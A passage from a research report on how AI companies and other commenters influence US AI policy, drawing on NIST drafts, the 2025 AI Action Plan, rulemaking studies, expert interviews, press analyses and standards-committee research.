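Requests to keep existing text are even weaker evidence of influence. The Federation of American Scientists asked NIST to retain its statement that AI risks vary from long-term to short-term and from widespread to local. NIST kept the statement, but doing so required no change to the draft. The request may have saved the statement from deletion, or nobody may have wanted to delete it.

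The public file is also incomplete. NIST reported drawing on three workshops, discussions at public forums and "many small group meetings", as well as written comments. The published drafts would look the same whether a company raised an idea in one of those meetings and repeated it in a letter months later, or a NIST official suggested the wording and the company sent it back.

Shared wording helps with some of these problems. NIST is very unlikely to have written the same 21 words as Amazon independently, so the passage on developers and deployers is good evidence that NIST took text from a commenter. Someone other than Amazon may also have sent those words, since companies and associations share drafts. A thorough search would check the passage against every comment on the second draft.

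Wording is also better evidence that companies influenced individual sentences than that they influenced the agenda. The companies changed how NIST described several risks, but the framework's list of qualities for trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and fairness, changed little between the second draft and the final version. NIST had named most of those qualities in its original request for information, before it received any of these letters.

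### Generative AI and misuse

NIST supplemented the framework in 2024 with its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1). The April draft contained more than 400 suggested actions, and by July NIST had cut them to just over 200. It kept information integrity, bias and environmental effects among the risks. Companies had an interest in a shorter list, but so did other readers. Crediting industry with the cut would require finding which actions NIST removed and who had objected to them.

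A document's scope can matter more than its wording. In 2024 NIST also drafted AI 800-1, guidance on preventing misuse of foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, commented on the first and second drafts. In its second letter, it objected that the guidance didn't help developers prevent improper bias or avoid facilitating unlawful discrimination.

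A comparison of the two drafts might show no company asking NIST to remove discrimination as a topic, because a guide to deliberate misuse has little room for it. If industry influenced the choice to focus on misuse, it would have done so before the first draft, when NIST decided which risks needed their own guide, so comments on the drafts would not show that influence.

### The Action Plan's additions and deletions

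The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, about four months after it stopped taking comments. It released no public draft, so the comments can only be compared with the finished plan. That comparison provides much weaker evidence than NIST's successive versions do, because nobody outside the government can see what officials had written before they read the comments.

The plan called for NIST's centre to work with the developers of advanced AI to evaluate it for national security risks. It also proposed guidance to help federal agencies evaluate AI for their own work, and investment in places to test AI under realistic conditions. These testing proposals covered much of what Palantir had wanted.

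The plan's approach to the most capable models looks very similar to the voluntary partnership OpenAI proposed. Anthropic got part of what it asked for. NIST's institute continued under a new name, but the plan didn't make testing compulsory.

The order of events weakens the case for influence here. The Commerce Department had announced the renamed centre seven weeks before the plan appeared, so the administration had already decided to keep a testing centre that worked with companies. That decision could still have been a response to the March letters.

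The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its risk framework. There is little sign that industry prompted this, since its letters to the White House rarely mentioned discrimination or equity. President Trump had ordered an end to federal diversity programmes on 20 January 2025, more than two weeks before the White House asked for comments. The administration's existing policy is a much simpler explanation for the instruction than lobbying by an AI company.

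The list also fits the framework rather loosely. The framework's "Govern" function does prioritize "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", so NIST would have specific text to delete there. But the words "misinformation" and "climate change" don't appear in the text of Part 1, where NIST explains AI's risks. Its closest references to climate change are passages on sustainability, the environment and the energy that computing requires. Anyone who drafted the instruction from a close reading of the framework, as ITI's or Amazon's staff could have, would probably have worded it differently.

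In 2021, ITI asked NIST to make "inclusiveness" one of the framework's principles and recommended training AI on data that represent a wide range of people, partly to reduce bias. ITI could have changed its position over the next four years, especially after a change of president, and said so in a private meeting. But its public record does not support the White House on the deletion.

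## Whether comments change rules: the statistical studies

Amazon and ITI got some of their wording into NIST's framework, but one framework can't show whether companies usually do better than other commenters. Since the 1990s, political scientists have studied this question using binding federal rules, because they can compare the proposed and final versions of dozens of rules at once. They still disagree about how much comments matter.

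### Does business do better?

Marissa Martino Golden (1998), in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process*, asked who takes part in rulemaking and whose voices agencies hear. Tran and colleagues list her study and one by Nixon, Howard and DeWitt (2002), on comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), among the early studies that found little evidence of disproportionate business influence. Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, also counts Golden among the scholars who argued that few major changes happen during the comment period. If so, neither companies nor anyone else gains much from commenting.

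*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

That last result is hard to apply to AI. Organised groups send most of the comments on a typical federal rule, according to Susan Webb Yackee's review, but individuals sent most of the comments in the 2023 docket on AI accountability. Companies and industry groups sent only about 6% of those that Imbue counted. Applied literally, the result would predict that they had little influence, but a 6% business share probably doesn't mean the same thing in that docket as it would in a typical one.

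Another study by Yackee (2006), *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, covered 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups. Yackee found that the groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention, but that the president's attention did not reduce their influence. In her review, she adds that agencies also responded less to groups when Congress had given the agency clear authority for a rule. Commenters seem to have the most influence when an agency has discretion.

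None of this proves that agencies favour companies for bad reasons. The review notes that businesses often bring specialised knowledge and officials tend to pay more attention to technical arguments than to moral or personal ones. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulators who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) found a similar pattern in comments that members of Congress sent to the SEC between 2010 and 2022. The SEC cited the better comments more often, but it didn't favour committee chairs or members of the majority party.

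An official who prefers good data will therefore often agree with whoever can afford to collect it. A statistical advantage for business fits both the "useful expertise" and capture readings. Yackee draws this distinction in a study of 36 Department of Transportation rules. Businesses took part heavily and seemed to influence some rules, but they didn't dominate. She suggests that state and local officials may have protected the agency from capture by giving it different information.

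### Coalitions with one message

Several studies have examined whether commenters have more influence when they agree. Nelson and Yackee (2012), in *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change*, linked policy change to coalitions whose members send the agency the same message. Yackee's review groups that paper with two others on the early development of Transportation Department rules; together they drew on 36 rules and almost 500 comments. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, also argued that groups have more influence when they agree. They studied over 1,500 regulations at a later stage, when the White House reviews an agency's work.

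A coalition's make-up may matter as much as its unity. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) studied organisations' joint comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but not those from coalitions dominated by business. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2006 finding of a business advantage, because many separate company letters are different from a joint letter signed mostly by companies.

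A mixed group, including Amazon and the research centre CSET, asked NIST to extend its frameworks to AI agents. Dwidar's result suggests that this group would be more persuasive than trade associations asking for flexibility on their own. However, its members wrote separately.

### How researchers measure influence

Researchers usually have human coders read each comment and record whether its author wants a stricter or looser rule. The coders then compare the proposed rule with the final one and record which way it moved. The researchers then test statistically whether rules tend to move in the direction that a given type of commenter requested.

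Suppose an agency proposes requiring factories to report chemical spills within 24 hours. A trade association asks for 72 hours, an environmental group asks for 12, and the final rule allows 48. The coder would record a move in the association's direction, although the association got only half the extra time it wanted.

Coding only the overall direction of change can hide that a rule became stricter in one clause and looser in another. In her study of 40 rules from four agencies, Yackee therefore also had coders check the main changes each commenter requested, and she found that many of them appeared in the final rules. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, instead groups commenters into coalitions, and its author judged by hand whether each coalition got the outcome it sought.

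Small requests are also easier to grant, as NIST's changes to its framework suggest. *When Will They Listen?*, which examined rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies changed the text more than half the time when commenters asked only for clearer language, and much less often when they asked for a change in policy.

Even a perfect match between a request and a change may have another cause:

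- **White House review.** Haeder and Yackee found that lobbying at this stage was associated with changes to rules. In later work they found that the text of rules that attracted such lobbying changed by 18% on average during the final review. A company that loses in its public comment can try again there, and a researcher who compares only the proposed and final rules will give the comment the credit.
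- **Private conversations.** Companies often talk to officials before an agency publishes a proposal. If they persuade the agency then, the proposal already contains what they want and no later change shows up in the data.
- **Bargaining.** An agency that expects complaints can propose a stricter rule than it really wants and then "concede" the difference.
- **Politics.** A new president or a court decision may push a rule in the same direction as industry's comments.

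These problems can make commenters look more or less powerful than they are, so a larger sample of rules won't necessarily fix them. Yackee acknowledges that most of this research is observational, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about cause.

### Most changes happen where nobody commented

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tried to avoid coarse measurement by tracking individual obligations, such as a deadline, an exemption or a duty to report. They selected 36 rulemakings from 6,145 EPA dockets from 2010 to 2022, some at random within categories and some because they were extreme cases. The 36 rulemakings had attracted 70,075 comments.

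Rules that received more comments changed more. Within a single rule, though, neither the amount of comment on an obligation nor the type of commenter was clearly related to how that obligation changed. Controversial rules may both attract more comments and need more revision, so rules with more comments could change more even if officials ignored the comments.

Fan and Yao also found that most revisions affected obligations that no commenter had addressed. They argue that this is inconsistent with comments being a primary driver of what happens to obligations. The finding seriously weakens the claim that industry caused every favourable change, but comments could still have some indirect effect. If a commenter persuades an agency to exempt small factories, the agency may also have to rewrite reporting and monitoring duties that nobody mentioned. The EPA may also have made some changes after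 private meetings or White House review.

Where most commenters on an obligation were organisations, the changes were mostly editorial. Editorial changes can matter, as NIST's edit to its definition of safety showed, but overall this result suggests that organised commenters made modest gains.

Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, also argues that researchers should study individual obligations rather than whole documents. The figure in his title should make us cautious when a change to a rule matches a commenter's request. If agencies drop or alter most of what they propose, a commenter who asks for a change has a good chance of seeing one even if nobody read the letter.

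### Citing a comment isn't the same as following it

When an agency mentions a comment in its discussion of a final rule, the comment has not necessarily changed the rule. Alexander Love (2026) tested this in *Hearing, Not Heeding*, using 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' account of the study, about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came without any change to the binding text.

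Love found that agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. He argues that agencies want a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A company with good lawyers is more likely to sue, so officials have good reason to answer its comment carefully before rejecting it. A researcher who counted only citations could mistake this caution for influence.

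The remaining third isn't a success rate either. An agency can change a rule in response to a comment without doing what the commenter asked, or cite one company for a change that twenty others also requested.

The number of comments seems to matter even less. Tran and colleagues cite *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that mass comment campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. If the same is true of AI, the thousands of individual comments about copyright that make up most of the Action Plan docket may have had little effect. But measuring influence by the final text can't capture every effect, because a delayed rule, such as the one on menthol cigarettes, has no final text.

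### When companies fund other commenters

Officials often trust a company's argument more when somebody with different interests makes it too. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) investigated whether the company funds some of these other commenters. They linked comments on US rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of donations by the charitable foundations of large American companies. Their sample included 16,008 comments from 892 companies and 52,488 from 11,002 non-profits that had received grants.

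In one example from Bertrand and colleagues, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve poorer families' access to housing and credit. The next year both commented on a rule that would make lenders keep 5% of the risk on all but the safest mortgages. Both wanted a looser definition of a safe mortgage and warned that large down payments would keep people from buying homes. The researchers don't claim that either organisation was deceptive, and the institute could easily have held this view without the money, but an official reading the two letters would still want to know about the grant.

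The table gives their main results. A "recent" donation is one from the same year as the comment or the year before.

| What they measured | Difference associated with a recent donation |
|---|---|
| Chance that a company and a non-profit comment on the same rule | 76% higher |
| Similarity between their comments | 6.1% of a standard deviation higher |
| Similarity between the company's comment and the agency's discussion of the final rule, if the non-profit also commented | About 16% of a standard deviation higher |
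| How often the agency names the company, if the non-profit also commented | 33% more often |

The 76% increase is from a low baseline. For any given company, non-profit and year, the chance that both commented on the same rule was only 0.175%, and a recent donation added 0.133 percentage points. The comparison is within the same pair over time, so the increase can't be explained by a drug company and a health charity always taking an interest in the same rules. With stricter controls for each organisation's activity in a given year, the increase fell to 46%. Donations made the year after a comment showed no such relationship under those controls.

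The evidence on what the non-profits wrote is weaker, because the 6.1% result is small and only marginally significant. Bertrand and colleagues also compared the tone of the letters to check whether donors and recipients were using the same vocabulary to argue opposite sides. They found no sign of systematic opposition, but a donation didn't bring the tone measurably closer.

The paper offers two explanations. Some non-profits may change their position in return for money, which the paper calls "comments for sale". Alternatively, a company may fund a group that already agrees with it, so that the group can afford to take part. The second explanation is more innocent, but officials who don't know about the grant can still be misled, because they will read the non-profit's decision to comment as a sign of independent concern.

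Their results on final rules show that the company got the agency's attention, but not necessarily the rule it wanted. The researchers compared comments with the agency's published discussion because the binding text is written so differently from a letter, and, as Love found, agencies often discuss comments they reject. The result for naming companies comes only from agencies that regularly name commenters. Across all agencies, the estimates were much smaller, and some weren't statistically significant.

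The study casts more doubt on counting comments as independent voices. On the most important rules, agencies received three comments from non-profits with financial ties to commenting companies for every five comments from companies. About half of those non-profit comments involved a recent donation. A tally that treats all these comments as separate opinions, or as proof that business and civil society agree, will overstate the breadth of support. Dwidar's diverse coalitions raise the same question, since a company that knows officials like diversity has a reason to pay other groups to join its coalition.

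Tran and colleagues called civil society groups "honest brokers" in AI dockets without checking who funded them. Repeating Bertrand and colleagues' study on those dockets would be useful, but it would probably miss many funding ties because its data don't include gifts made directly by a company or its executives. Older and larger companies are also more likely to have foundations, and many leading AI developers are young companies with rich founders.

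### What carries over to requests for information

An RFI has no proposed text, so coders can't use the standard method of recording whether the rule moved towards a commenter. The nearest substitute is to compare the comments with the first draft that follows and to count only the risks or tests that the agency hadn't already named in its request. Prompt injection wouldn't count in the agents docket, for instance, because NIST's notice had already mentioned hostile inputs.

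NIST also faces less legal pressure to respond to comments. Levin (2025) explains that courts long treated an agency's obligation to respond as part of judging whether a rule was arbitrary, until the Supreme Court described it about a decade ago as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act. NIST does not have that duty, so it has less need to cite a well-funded company just to protect itself in court.

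Even binding rules don't always go through the process these researchers studied. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes interim final rules, which take effect before the public can comment. Results from the 1990s and 2000s may therefore be a poor guide to how agencies treat comments now.

The best evidence for AI requests comes from the Transportation Department studies, because each of the 36 rules began with an advance notice that asked for comments before the agency had proposed anything. Yackee reports in her review that early commenters had a strong role in setting the agenda. They seemed to affect what went into the proposals and to stop some unwanted regulations before they were proposed. She also surveyed early participants and found that private conversations with officials seemed to have both effects too.

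Blocking a rule before it is proposed is the kind of influence that Bachrach and Baratz worried about, and most of the larger studies can't detect it because they begin with a published proposal. However, the Transportation Department was considering binding rules, which industry had a strong reason to block. Companies usually have less to fear from a voluntary NIST guide.

Yackee wrote in 2019 that political scientists had almost never studied agency guidance empirically. Her findings about Congress suggest that companies could have more influence over guidance than over rules, since an agency writing guidance often has more freedom over what to include and fewer politicians watching. But if Fan and Yao's results apply to guidance, officials may write most of it according to their own priorities, whatever commenters ask for.

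## What interviews and press studies say about AI industry influence

Yackee's surveys suggest that private conversations with officials can affect a proposal before it is published. Dockets don't record those conversations, so researchers have also interviewed people who work close to AI policy and collected press reports.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, under the Biden administration, so they don't cover the AI Action Plan or NIST's renamed testing centre.

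### Who the experts were and what they feared

Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of those in Europe. Wei and colleagues found interviewees through their employers, published lists of experts, Google searches and referrals, and tried to include a range of ideological views.

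The researchers didn't contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so no interviewee could give an insider's account of why such a company made its requests. Many interviewees also worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention.

The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The counts show how many experts considered a channel important after seeing it on a list, not how often companies use it or how well it works.

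| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that lack computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing outside experts as out of date |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
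| Information overload | 1 | Industry's many comments on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |

Only one expert raised information overload, the problem at the centre of Wagner's theory, and Wei and colleagues describe the NIST case as a possible and limited example of it. Other interviewees liked notice-and-comment procedures because they can give civil society groups more access to officials. If the experts were right, the industry exerts most of its influence outside the public comment process.

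Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A researcher who reads only the published letters would miss this.

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none at all. Some feared exemptions for particular companies, or rules that put the burden on businesses using AI models rather than on developers. Amazon had asked NIST for something similar, with deployers responsible for creating a trustworthy system.

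Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. One of them thought AI developers weren't yet trying to do this because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products, a reason that has become much less convincing since early 2024. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

Most interviewees didn't believe companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence companies had. The study is therefore better evidence that companies were trying to influence policy than that they had succeeded. It also left out ways their influence might benefit the public, so it can't show whether that influence did more harm than good.

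### How companies set the agenda

According to the experts, companies influence what policymakers think the problem is by presenting safety and innovation as opposites, or by holding workshops on which AI risks matter most. An AI ethics researcher complained that the attention paid to generated text and images had let people ignore the use of AI in policing, surveillance and war.

The same researcher thought companies influenced how people measure harm. In the researcher's view, companies had treated demographic diversity in generated images as "the holy grail" of AI ethics, although it was a tiny part of the problem. A model could do well on a diversity test while nobody measured its effects on jobs or inequality.

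A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. The military knows the numbers better and can produce more of them, so its critics tend to lose. Another interviewee worried that turning a political question into a technical one leaves out groups with a stake in the answer. This could easily happen at NIST, whose work is technical by design.

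Companies can also write their own policies and let governments build on them. The experts' examples included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more capable, and the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Wei and colleagues note that self-regulation can be beneficial and that this kind of agenda setting isn't always harmful.

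Trade associations add to the effect by making a position look like the consensus of a whole industry. An expert at a technical research organisation called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence". The overlap between TechNet's and CCIA's letters on AI agents is therefore more important, because an official could take it as a sign that the industry agrees.

These accounts explain how agenda setting could work, but they can't show what officials would have done without it. For instance, American officials had their own reasons to worry about China. The experts were also anonymous, so other researchers can't easily check their accounts.

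### Why news coverage gives a different picture

News articles usually name the companies involved, so others can check what they report. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 articles for what they call mechanisms of capture. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, bribery, "playing victim" and disregarding existing laws, and recorded 249 instances.

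The team drew 25 of the 100 articles at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. To find them, the team searched Google News, kept Reuters stories with a word such as "Musk", "antitrust" or "summit" in the title, removed irrelevant ones and sampled the rest.

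The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 articles as coverage of those events, but only the 75 Reuters stories came from that search.

Two researchers read each article separately, marked every mechanism they found and copied the supporting passage. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any mechanism they couldn't agree on.

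In one case, a researcher labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label. Discussions like this make the final labels more consistent, but two other researchers could easily have counted more or fewer than 249 instances.

Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40% of the articles from the forum and 3% of the Reuters stories, and people moving between government and industry in 24% and 5%. People who study corporate influence are likely to share articles about it, so the Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary coverage.

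Even the Reuters figures reflect news coverage more than influence. Advocacy came up as important in 13 of the 17 interviews, but the press rarely reports on a private dinner with an official. It does report on lawsuits and public fights with regulators, and the team added to this bias by choosing periods when governments were arguing over AI rules. Searching titles for "antitrust" also made the team more likely to find stories about companies accused of breaking competition law.

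Routine cooperation gets even less press coverage. Reuters, for example, had little reason to report that Amazon had found a misquoted definition in a NIST draft. A count based on news stories will therefore exaggerate open conflict and miss much of the quiet lobbying and useful technical advice.

Some of the 27 mechanisms also fall outside the usual meaning of capture. A company that ignores copyright law, for example, breaks a rule but does not necessarily influence the people who write it. The researchers' list of narratives used to justify capture includes the argument that lawmakers misunderstand technology, an argument that can be self-serving but can also be true.

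The list of common arguments may be the most useful result for a study of comments. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15, and companies made similar arguments to the White House in 2025. But Birhane and colleagues didn't test whether officials had taken the arguments from companies, and they write that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes well beyond what they measured.

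### When safety testing becomes an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can also influence regulation by doing useful safety work. They build on legal scholar Tim Wu's account of how designers of file-sharing networks used code to get around copyright law. They say some AI techniques can help companies avoid existing laws, while others, including safety evaluations, can steer future laws towards voluntary standards.

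Their argument about evaluations begins with companies' voluntary frameworks, which promise stronger safeguards if a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. These promises only work if tests can detect the danger, so companies describe their tests as rigorous. But when a government considers binding rules, the same companies say the science of testing is still immature. The proposed solution is more research, which then makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific.

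Yew and Judge support this by quoting the companies. In a 2023 response to a request for comment, OpenAI called methods for evaluating AI risks "nascent" and wanted the government to help develop them. In 2024, commenting on SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, Anthropic wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly argues in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that the US government let industry-centred expertise lead its approach to AI, and that much of the industry then fought even the narrow requirements in SB 1047.

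The companies' two claims are compatible, though, because a test can be good enough to make a developer more careful and still too unreliable to decide who gets fined. NIST also acknowledged in its risk framework that experts lacked consensus on how to measure AI risks, so companies didn't invent the problem. And by March 2025 Anthropic was asking the White House for compulsory testing in some circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with wanting purely voluntary rules.

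Yew and Judge argue that a safety technique can protect people and delay regulation at the same time, without claiming that the techniques fail to protect people. One way to judge a company's claim that the science is immature is to ask how good the tests would have to become before the company would accept a binding rule. A company that could never answer would look much more like the ones Yew and Judge describe.

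Yew and Judge also worry about how officials describe technical methods. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model partly by having AI systems judge its answers against written principles. Yew and Judge report that a European Parliament document said the method "ensures" that the model follows those principles. No training method can guarantee that, and officials who believe otherwise might see less need for human oversight.

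### The case for listening to companies

People who defend industry's role point out that developers know things about their models that nobody else does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security problems, monitoring how customers use a model and giving the government access to it before release. An agency that wrote rules about these tasks without consulting developers would probably get some of the rules wrong.

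Ball proposes that government-approved private bodies certify developers who choose to take part. In return, those developers would get protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Yew and Judge might see this as another attempt to steer regulation towards voluntary measures. Ball argues that AI changes too quickly for traditional regulators to keep up, and that several competing bodies could try different approaches.

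Wei and colleagues accept that agencies need industry's expertise. The former congressional staffer they interviewed described a hearing where former senior officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, offered "genuinely helpful information" mixed with things that suited the company. Amazon's suggestions to NIST were a similar mixture.

Companies also disagree with each other. One of the experts warned against treating the industry as "monolithic", and companies split over open models and compulsory testing in their letters to the White House. Wallsten and Oh Lam thought the market for AI agents was too fragmented for one company to dominate NIST's work. When companies disagree, officials can hear objections to each company's claims from people who understand the technology.

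This protection disappears when rivals want the same thing. It may not help much when they disagree, either, because Carpenter and Moss say that the actions of only part of an industry can cause capture. The companies that lose an argument might be as unhappy with the result as the public.

### Reverse regulatory capture

In the classic theory of capture, established companies seek strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply with them. A large AI developer that asks for licences or compulsory testing can therefore expect accusations of regulatory capture. But if lawmakers drop a rule because of such accusations, the companies that opposed it all along benefit. Some writers call the use of these accusations to defeat rules "reverse regulatory capture".

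Accusations of regulatory capture can be self-serving even when they are true. Some companies may really want to burden their competitors, and others may use that fact to avoid regulation they would dislike anyway. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that complain about capture when the complaint seems to serve their own interests. One of their examples is the evidence that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted to a UK House of Lords committee.

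They also cite a 2021 study by L. Adler, who found that talk of regulatory capture helped legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry.

The argument against AI-specific laws can also be sincere. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that big technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that regulators can't gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge they would need. He would rather rely on existing general law, such as the law on fraud and compensation for harm. He sees industry's superior knowledge and the risk of capture as reasons to write fewer new rules. Wei and colleagues respond to the same problems by asking for more expertise in government.

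Carpenter and Moss object to treating capture as an automatic reason to deregulate. They argue that much capture is probably weak enough that the regulation is still worth having. Carpenter similarly wrote in a ProMarket essay that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole regulatory system.

The obvious defence against reverse capture is to be equally suspicious of companies that oppose rules and companies that ask for them. It also helps to check whether a company's position changed when its financial interests did. Neither check can prove why a company holds a view, but both make it harder to use the word "capture" to end the discussion.

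### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, with its tests of public interest, policy change and industry intent, applies to both sides of this argument. Carpenter (2013) warns in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that policy can match an industry's wishes for several reasons other than capture. For example, officials may have represented companies as they would other groups, or the public and the industry may have wanted the same thing.

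The standard is very demanding. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline business, probably comes closest to meeting it of any American case, but they have doubts even about that one.

In a case described by Yew and Judge, Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempted many free and open-source systems, though not those it classed as high-risk. The law partly matched Google's request, but this doesn't show that lawmakers would have refused the exemption without Google, or that the exemption harms the public. In the same submission, Google argued that techniques for protecting privacy should take priority over the law's requirements on datasets, but the final text contains no explicit exemption for those techniques.

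The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to define the public interest. A rule that looked captured by industry to one expert might have looked sensible to another. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, so it is a reasonable goal to start from. A researcher could then look for a specific safeguard that a company had persuaded officials to weaken and show that the change made harm more likely.

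Even deciding whether an industry has benefited can be difficult. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* gives a hypothetical example in which companies persuade a regulator to weaken a proposed rule, reducing its cost to them from tens of billions of dollars to billions. The companies have gained from lobbying, but they are still worse off than they would be without the rule.

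Similarly, defenders of the companies who say a comment supplied useful expertise would need to show that the information was correct and that officials would have written something worse without it. Amazon's correction of the misquoted safety definition was accurate, but the new definition left out psychological harm, so it is less clear that the public gained.

An accusation of reverse capture also needs evidence that talk of capture changed a decision, which Adler tried to provide for Boston. For AI, Wei and colleagues show only that some accusations of capture seem to suit the companies making them. Carpenter and Moss do not accept that kind of match with a company's interests as proof.

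## Who sits on standards committees and what their presence changes

When a company writes to NIST, it has no say in what the agency does with the letter. It has more influence if it sends an employee to a committee that writes a formal technical standard. The employee can help draft the text and object to wording, and the committee has to try to resolve the objection. Researchers can sometimes find out who joins these committees and how active they are, which is firmer evidence than an anonymous interview.

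### How a consensus committee works

Standards bodies use "consensus" to mean something short of full agreement. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, quotes the American National Standards Institute's definition, which requires substantial agreement among the affected interests, or "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity". The committee must also consider every objection and try to resolve it, so a minority can usually delay a standard even when it can't stop it.

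The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the internet, runs an unusually open version of this process. Anyone can post a draft, and participants argue over it by email and at three meetings a year. The working group's chair then decides whether the group has reached "rough consensus", which implies support from well over half of the active participants. A review board asks the whole IETF for final comments before it publishes the standard.

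Companies join the committees of CEN-CENELEC, the European standards body, through national organisations such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR. A company pays a membership fee and can then ask to join the national delegation, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Experts draft the standards in working groups, where they represent themselves and their employers, not their countries.

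The draft then goes to a public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that people in member countries can comment even if they don't belong to a national standards body. The committee meets to resolve the comments, and the national delegations vote. ETUC and three other EU-funded organisations, which represent consumers, environmental interests and small firms, have a right to take part but not to vote.

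The fee is small for a multinational, but taking part in the work costs far more than the fee. Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel bills. ETUC's representative described following the AI committee and collecting feedback as a full-time job, and an expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

Many members do very little. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. An accurate list of a hundred members could therefore give a poor idea of who controls the text.

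Drafting often begins with a blank page and an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in European AI standardisation for years, said that companies submit their internal policies at this stage. A company has less to change when the standard is closer to its existing policy. Amazon and ITI had a similar advantage when they sent sentences that NIST could paste into its framework.

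### Clubs outside the committee

Some of the best evidence on committee influence comes from mobile phone standards. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), founded in 1998, coordinates the specifications for UMTS, a third-generation mobile system. During this work, some of its members also formed and joined dozens of industry consortia in closely related fields.

Leiponen (2005), in *Clubs and Standards*, describes how a company could use these "clubs" to build support for a proposal and settle the difficult trade-offs with its partners before 3GPP's other members had seen anything. The formal committee would then receive a more polished proposal and could decide faster. But smaller firms and competing groups might find it hard to reopen a design that several large companies had already agreed on.

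Firms with more connections to other members through outside groups were also more influential inside 3GPP, even after Leiponen controlled for their size, patents, industry and private alliances. But influential firms may simply join more groups, and a company with a large standards department has the staff both to join groups and to gain influence. Leiponen acknowledged that data from a single period couldn't show which came first.

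Leiponen's *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008) addresses this problem by following firms over time and using a merger of consortia and the entry of Asian firms as natural experiments. Both events changed firms' connections without those firms deciding to join another consortium. For example, a firm in a small consortium that merges with a larger one gains new contacts through the merger. If it then becomes more active in 3GPP, its existing ambitions are a less convincing explanation for the increase.

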